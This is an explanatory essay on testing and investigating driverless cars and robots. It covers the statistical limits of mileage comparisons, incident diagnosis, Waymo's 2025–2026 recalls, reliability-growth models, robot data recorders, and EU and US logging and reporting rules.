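These results don't apply to other companies. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a rate. As a result, there is no common yardstick, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the current system can't support continuous monitoring as fleets expand. Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, so a recent version could be worse than the average without visibly changing the average.

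### Dangerous states behind a low average

A fleet of driverless cars could be far safer than human drivers overall and still have an erroneous state that is certain to kill. Suppose a car kills someone every time it meets one particular scene, and the fleet meets that scene on average once in a billion miles. This adds only 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about a tenth of the human rate that Kalra and Paddock use. A test of 275 million miles would have a 76% chance of never meeting the scene.

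The average can also change quickly when the surroundings do. If the same fleet expands, with the same software, to a city where the scene occurs once in 10 million miles, that one state causes 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it could not have revealed the problem behind its November 2026 recall. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the recall came after Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 times.

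Once testers know about a dangerous scene, they can reproduce it instead of waiting for it. The zero-failure rule then applies to encounters rather than miles. If a car handles 59 versions of the scene without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 5% of such encounters, provided the versions represent what happens on the road. For the Cruise accident, that would mean placing a dummy in 59 positions beside and partly under a stopped car, and checking each time that the car stays still.

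## How are faults identified after robots enter service?

Testers can reproduce a dangerous scene only after somebody has identified it. Once a robot is in service, an incident often reveals one. Investigators then work backwards from what the robot did to the error in its internal state, and then to the fault or functional insufficiency that caused the error.

### From an incident to a fix

Suppose a warehouse vehicle crosses the edge of a marked walkway and knocks someone's leg. Investigators first copy the vehicle's logs, because many robots overwrite old recordings and a restart can erase data held in memory. They also copy the software, map and settings before a technician updates the vehicle, so that later tests can run the same code that failed.

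Investigators next rebuild the timeline. Each device records the time from its own clock, and the clocks rarely agree exactly. At 1 metre per second, a discrepancy of 0.3 seconds misplaces the vehicle by 30 centimetres, which matters when the position error is only half a metre. Investigators can align the clocks using an event that several devices recorded, such as the jolt of the collision. They then compare what was really there, what the software calculated and what the vehicle did at each moment, to find when the software's calculations first became wrong. In this case, the position estimate might have jumped by 0.5 metres eight seconds before the collision, when the software misidentified a shiny steel drum as one of the wall reflectors it uses to navigate.

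The investigators replay the recorded sensor data through the same software to see whether the jump happens again. A replay is reliable only as long as the software behaves as it did during the incident. After the Tempe crash, Uber replayed its recording through revised software that braked earlier. Once the software braked, the recorded data no longer matched what the car's sensors would have measured. To study what would have happened next, investigators need a simulation in which the scene responds to the robot.

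Investigators can change one factor at a time in the simulation. If the vehicle stays in its lane when they remove the drum, the drum was necessary for the accident. They can also put the drum back and correct the position estimate, or halve the speed. Several changes may each prevent the accident, so someone still has to decide which to make. In the Cruise accident, for example, correcting either the location of the impact or the map label would probably have kept the car still. The method can miss faults if two were each enough to cause the accident, because the accident still happens unless both are corrected together.

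Investigators can search the fleet's logs to see whether the same error has occurred elsewhere. Searching for sudden jumps in the position estimate, rather than for collisions, would also find errors that occurred in empty aisles.

The fix might be to ignore any reflector that would move the estimate by more than 0.3 metres. But a vehicle that really had drifted by half a metre could no longer correct itself. To catch side effects like this, engineers run the new version on the original incident, the similar events from the fleet and many ordinary trips. They can then release it to a few vehicles before the rest.

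### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Few companies publish any of these steps. Some appear in Waymo's recall filings, because a company that recalls vehicles or equipment in the United States has to describe the defect to NHTSA and explain how it was discovered. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so its recalls consist of software updates or limits on where the cars may drive.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and amended on 2 July, covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The autumn figures below come from Waymo's next filing on the subject, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

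| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars, began a software update on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June |
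| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction | Withdrew from all freeways and recalled 4,488 cars |

Before Waymo's second recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the company's permit on 11 November, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited the three cars in the construction closure on Highway 101 and an incident on Highway 280 involving highway patrol vehicles. A widely shared video showed a Waymo car there trying to pass officers who were slowing the traffic. To justify its decision, the DMV needed to know only that the cars still entered construction zones after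 Waymo's corrective actions, not why they did so.

Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### What did the first diagnosis miss?

In its June filing, Waymo attributes the behaviour to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the software may have registered the closure correctly but given priority to something else, such as a slow lorry. In the second, it did not register the closure. Waymo does not specify which cars made which error, except that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. It also left the form's field for the cause blank. Waymo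 therefore describes the failure and two possible errors but doesn't identify a fault in the software.

The remedy dealt with both errors. In the version NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and extra operating procedures in general terms. The July version lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them and a lower speed when a car detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help.

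The incidents of 9 November are the most informative, because they closely resemble those of 18 May. In both, several cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. Whatever the June remedy achieved, it did not reliably prevent the kind of error that had prompted it. There are several possible reasons:

- The update may have improved recognition of the layouts of cones in Waymo's recordings but not of others.
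- A later software release may have weakened the improvement.
- Some of the cars may not have been part of the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The November recall also covers the sixth.
- The remedy may have worked at most closures, and the remaining failures became visible as the fleet met more of them.

The published details do not settle which is right, but the difference in wording between the two recalls may be significant. The June filing refers to "construction zones", while the November recall refers to closed freeway lanes, which also include lanes closed after a crash. Wilkins quotes a phrase about cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he links to the November filing but credits to the DMV. The phrase doesn't mention other hazards. Waymo may have concluded that its first description of the scene was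 too narrow and that recognition was the larger problem. However, a narrow description can't be the whole explanation, because the lanes on 9 November were closed for construction.

It is also too early to say that the update of 6 November failed. The June update took 13 days to reach every car, so if the November one spread at a similar pace, the three cars may not have received it yet.

Diagnosis matters less if the rest of the fleet can react to one car's mistake. On 18 May, seven cars made the same kind of error. If several of them entered the same closure, an alert from the first could have kept the others away before anyone knew the cause.

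### Gates, school buses and floods

The date of a recall is a poor guide to when a company found or fixed a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven such collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on it. The improved software reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, more than four months before the recall filing.

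NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the cause further than the other filings. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses, and corrected it with an update between 5 and 17 November.

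NHTSA began its investigation after a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA's investigators noted that Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles and was adding two million a week, and they judged that similar incidents had likely happened before. But Waymo's filing dates the first known event from this cause to 22 September, and the faulty release had reached most of the fleet only in mid-September. An estimate of how often the fault occurred should therefore have used only the miles driven with that release, a small part of the total.

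Outsiders also supplied evidence that the problem continued. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain an incident the district's bus cameras recorded on 19 December. A Waymo car drove past a bus in the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross, according to Education Week (2026).

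On 12 January 2026, another car passed a bus in Austin for a different reason. The car had stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the worker answered "No" and the car drove on. Correcting the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented this. Failures that look the same can have different causes, and fixing one cause does not remove the others.

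In November 2026, the regulator began reviewing whether Waymo's school-bus remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)). Both can be true, because later changes may have worked where the original remedy did not.

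The recall over flooded roads began with one event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says only that the car proceeded at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) adds that the flood swept it away. The car perceived the danger but responded wrongly, so a better water detector would not have helped. The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from roads where they might meet the same danger. NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure but asked for an amended filing with a final remedy.

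| Recall | Trigger | How it came to light | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 16 collisions in two years | Waymo's internal reviews and the regulator's investigation | New software |
| School buses, December 2025 | A release that changed predictions | Waymo's monitoring, a news report and the school district | New software |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | One car in flood water | Not stated, but Waymo acted the same day | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
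| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 13 entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area | Reviews by Waymo's safety committee | Freeway limits, then new software and operating procedures |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 11 entries | Waymo's filing doesn't settle who noticed first | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |

A limit on where the cars go takes effect quickly, and the company doesn't need to know the cause of the danger, only the places or conditions in which it arises. New software lets the service continue, but it depends on a correct diagnosis. It is sensible to start with a limit and lift it once the software is ready. Waymo took this approach in June, but its evidence that the software was ready was weak.

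### Reliability growth

Each successful fix leaves fewer faults, so a fleet's failure rate should fall as its engineers learn from incidents. This is called reliability growth. In a simple model that Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with *N* faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate *φ*. Developers find and remove one fault after every failure. After *i* fixes, the failure rate is

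*λ* = *φ*(*N* − *i*)

Twenty faults that each cause 0.1 failures per million miles together cause 2 failures per million miles, and fixing ten of them lowers the rate to 1.

The model assumes that every fix works and adds no new faults. If each fix has a probability *p* of adding a fault like the others, the expected rate becomes

*λ* = *φ*(*N* − *i*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 25%, ten fixes reduce the rate to 1.25 instead of 1. Real faults also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. If an update added one fault that caused 2 failures per million miles, the rate after ten good fixes would be 3, higher than at the start. Waymo's August 2025 release similarly increased how often its cars passed school buses.

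Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes too few times to show whether such entries were becoming more common. There were 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The second recall covered 16% more cars, so the number of entries per car was about 30% lower. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and it has not published how many closures its cars met in either period. Also, 15 of the 24 entries happened on just three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same error at the same closure, so 24 entries provide much less evidence than 24 independent failures would.

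### A flight recorder for robots

Waymo can investigate these events because its cars record a great deal of data, which many robots don't do. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status. A draft standard for such recorders followed in 2022, covering sensor data, motor actions and the control software's decisions.

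In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), Winfield and colleagues set out a process, modelled on air and rail investigations, in which investigators would combine data from the robot's recorder with witness accounts. They planned to try it on staged accidents, with volunteers playing the people involved and the investigators.

Witnesses and raw sensor data matter because a log of the robot's estimates includes any errors in those estimates. In the Cruise accident, the software's list of tracked objects did not indicate that a woman was under the car, but a side camera had recorded her legs. Raw images take up far more space, however. A household robot that stores 200 numbers 100 times a second, at 8 bytes each, produces about 14 gigabytes a day, so a one-terabyte drive could hold about ten weeks of data. Storing ten one-megabyte images a second would take 864 gigabytes a day and fill the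 same drive in little more than a day.

Designers can make the recorder keep images only when something like a sudden jolt triggers it. This would preserve images of most collisions, but not of a car driving past a school bus without touching anyone. Keeping video of somebody's home permanently would also seriously intrude on their privacy.

A complete record of inputs and actions isn't enough to explain why a robot with a learned policy acted as it did. Investigators can replay the inputs and change one at a time to see which ones affect the robot's actions, but they need the exact version of the policy. If the policy's actions are partly random, they also need the random numbers it used.

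### What do companies have to record and report?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires some logging. Control systems must be able to log interventions and every version of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market, and this log must remain available for five years after each upload. In machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour and operate with varying levels of autonomy, software-based safety systems must also record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.

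These duties are narrower than Winfield's proposal. The data serve only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. The logging rules therefore give an injured person or an independent investigator no right to see them. The one-year duty applies to the safety system, so it may not cover a learned policy that plans the robot's movements while a separate monitor protects people. It is also debatable whether a policy that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as self-evolving.

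A thorough investigation can take more than a year. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report on the American incidents to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators working to a similar timetable in Europe would have to secure the data early.

American rules for driverless cars put more emphasis on reporting. Companies must report certain crashes, and they have further duties after a recall. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) states that Waymo must submit eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones after its June recall. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That is useful when owners have to bring their cars to a garage, but Waymo updated its fleet in two weeks. Reporting how many closures the cars later met, and how often they entered the closed lanes, would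 reveal much more about whether the remedy worked.

Much less information is available about household and humanoid robots. The EU regulation excludes many household appliances, probably including robot vacuum cleaners, because other product laws cover them. In the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but the commission generally keeps these reports confidential until there is a recall or legal action. Humanoids in factories are covered by ordinary workplace injury rules, which don't require employers to report near misses. Neither set of rules requires manufacturers to publish how many hours their robots have run.

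Homes also have fewer outside observers than public roads. Bus cameras and a news report provided independent evidence about Waymo's cars. If a household robot drops a pan of hot water and narrowly misses a child, the only recording may be the robot's own.
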